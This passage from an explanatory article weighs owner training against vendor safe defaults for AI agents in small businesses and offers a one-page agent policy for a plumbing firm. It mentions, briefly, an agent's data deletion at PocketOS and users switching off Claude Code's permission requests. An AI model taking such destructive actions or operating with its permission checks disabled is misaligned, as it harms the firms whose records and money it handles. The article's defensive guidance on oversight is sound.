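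A proper test would cost little. Suppose 200 firms apply for a course, and a lottery gives half of them places in spring and the rest in autumn. In summer, somebody visits all 200 and checks whether the agent has its own login, whether the owner has opened a backup in the past three months, and whether she can disconnect the agent from her phone. If 50 of the 100 trained firms had a separate login and 30 of the others did, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI and the development centres jointly plan to reach at least 1,000 businesses through workshops, more than enough for such a test.

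### Train the owner or change the settings?

One argument for training is that only the owner knows her business. A vendor can't build in details such as where the heater is at a particular address, or whether a shopkeeper bought tiles for her shop or her own bathroom. Training also helps when an employee signs up for a free chatbot, which the safe settings in the firm's accounting program don't cover. ICAEW reports advice that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers with more capable agents, and recommends training based on each person's role and the situations they may face. Safe settings also protect a firm only while they stay on, and many Claude Code users have switched off at least some of its permission requests.

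The case for safe defaults starts with the owner's limited time. After a day on site, she would have to learn about access keys, read the vendor's terms and check settings that may change with the next update. Millions of owners would each have to do this, whereas a vendor can fix a dangerous setting once for all its customers. Railway's 48-hour undo now protects customers who have never heard of PocketOS. Intuit could likewise make its QuickBooks connector read-only by default, so that an owner who never opened the settings page would be safe from unwanted changes to her ledger. Vigilance is also hard to rely on, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Training might improve it, but nobody has shown that it does.

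Where the danger is the same in every firm, the case for safe defaults is stronger than the case for guidance to owners. No plumber or bookkeeper needs an agent that can change a supplier's bank details without telling anyone, so vendors should block this until the owner allows it. They could also keep an activity log, give each agent its own login and make deletions reversible for a few days, none of which requires the owner to learn anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already recommends secure defaults. But vendors have reasons to choose convenient ones, because every approval step makes a product seem slower than its rival. Bookkeep, for example, posts sales entries without approval by default.

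Owners still have to learn to make the decisions no vendor can make for them, such as which calls are emergencies and which quotes need a second look. Half an hour might be enough to learn this, but not to learn how to judge a vendor's security certificate, which is on the Australian checklist.

### A one-page policy for the plumbing firm

The owner could write the policy below in an evening and keep a copy in each van. The right-hand column gives the guidance behind each rule, though the guides don't spell out every detail. The weekly copy was added to the guidance because of the deletion at PocketOS, and the telephone call to suppliers because of payment fraud.

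| Rule | Based on |
|---|---|
| The owner is responsible for the agent. When she is away, the second plumber may switch it off. | Greenberg, on naming who is responsible |
| We use only the AI tools on the owner's list. Anyone who wants another asks her first. | National Cybersecurity Alliance |
| The agent has its own login to the calendar, price book and quoting program. It cannot open payroll or the bank account. | CIR Magazine, on traceable actions; Australian Cyber Security Centre, on limited access |
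| Nobody types a customer's name, address or door code into a free chatbot. | NFIB; SBTDC |
| The agent tells every caller that it is an AI. | NFIB, on openness with customers |
| The agent books ordinary visits. It passes emergencies and complaints to the on-call phone. | Australian Cyber Security Centre, on human involvement in high-stakes decisions |
| The owner reads every quote before it goes out. | Anthropic; National Cybersecurity Alliance |
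| The agent never sends money. The owner makes each transfer, and first telephones any supplier whose bank details have changed. | Anthropic, on approving payments |
| A new task starts as drafts only. The owner writes down the date and the number of errors before she lets the agent do it alone. | A&O Shearman, on gradual deployment |
| On Fridays, the owner reads the agent's activity log and copies the firm's records to a drive, which she then unplugs. | Infosecurity Magazine, on monitoring and planning for failure |
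| Anyone who sees the agent do something odd disconnects it, using the card in the van, and tells the owner. She writes down what happened. | CIR Magazine; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| We spend 15 minutes a month on the agent's latest mistakes, and reread this page whenever the software changes. | National Cybersecurity Alliance, on short training; Australian Cyber Security Centre, on regular review |

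The card in the van should list the bank's number above the vendor's. The Australian centre advises firms to contact the vendor first about problems with an AI tool, which is sensible for a wrong booking, but the bank may be the only one that can stop a payment.
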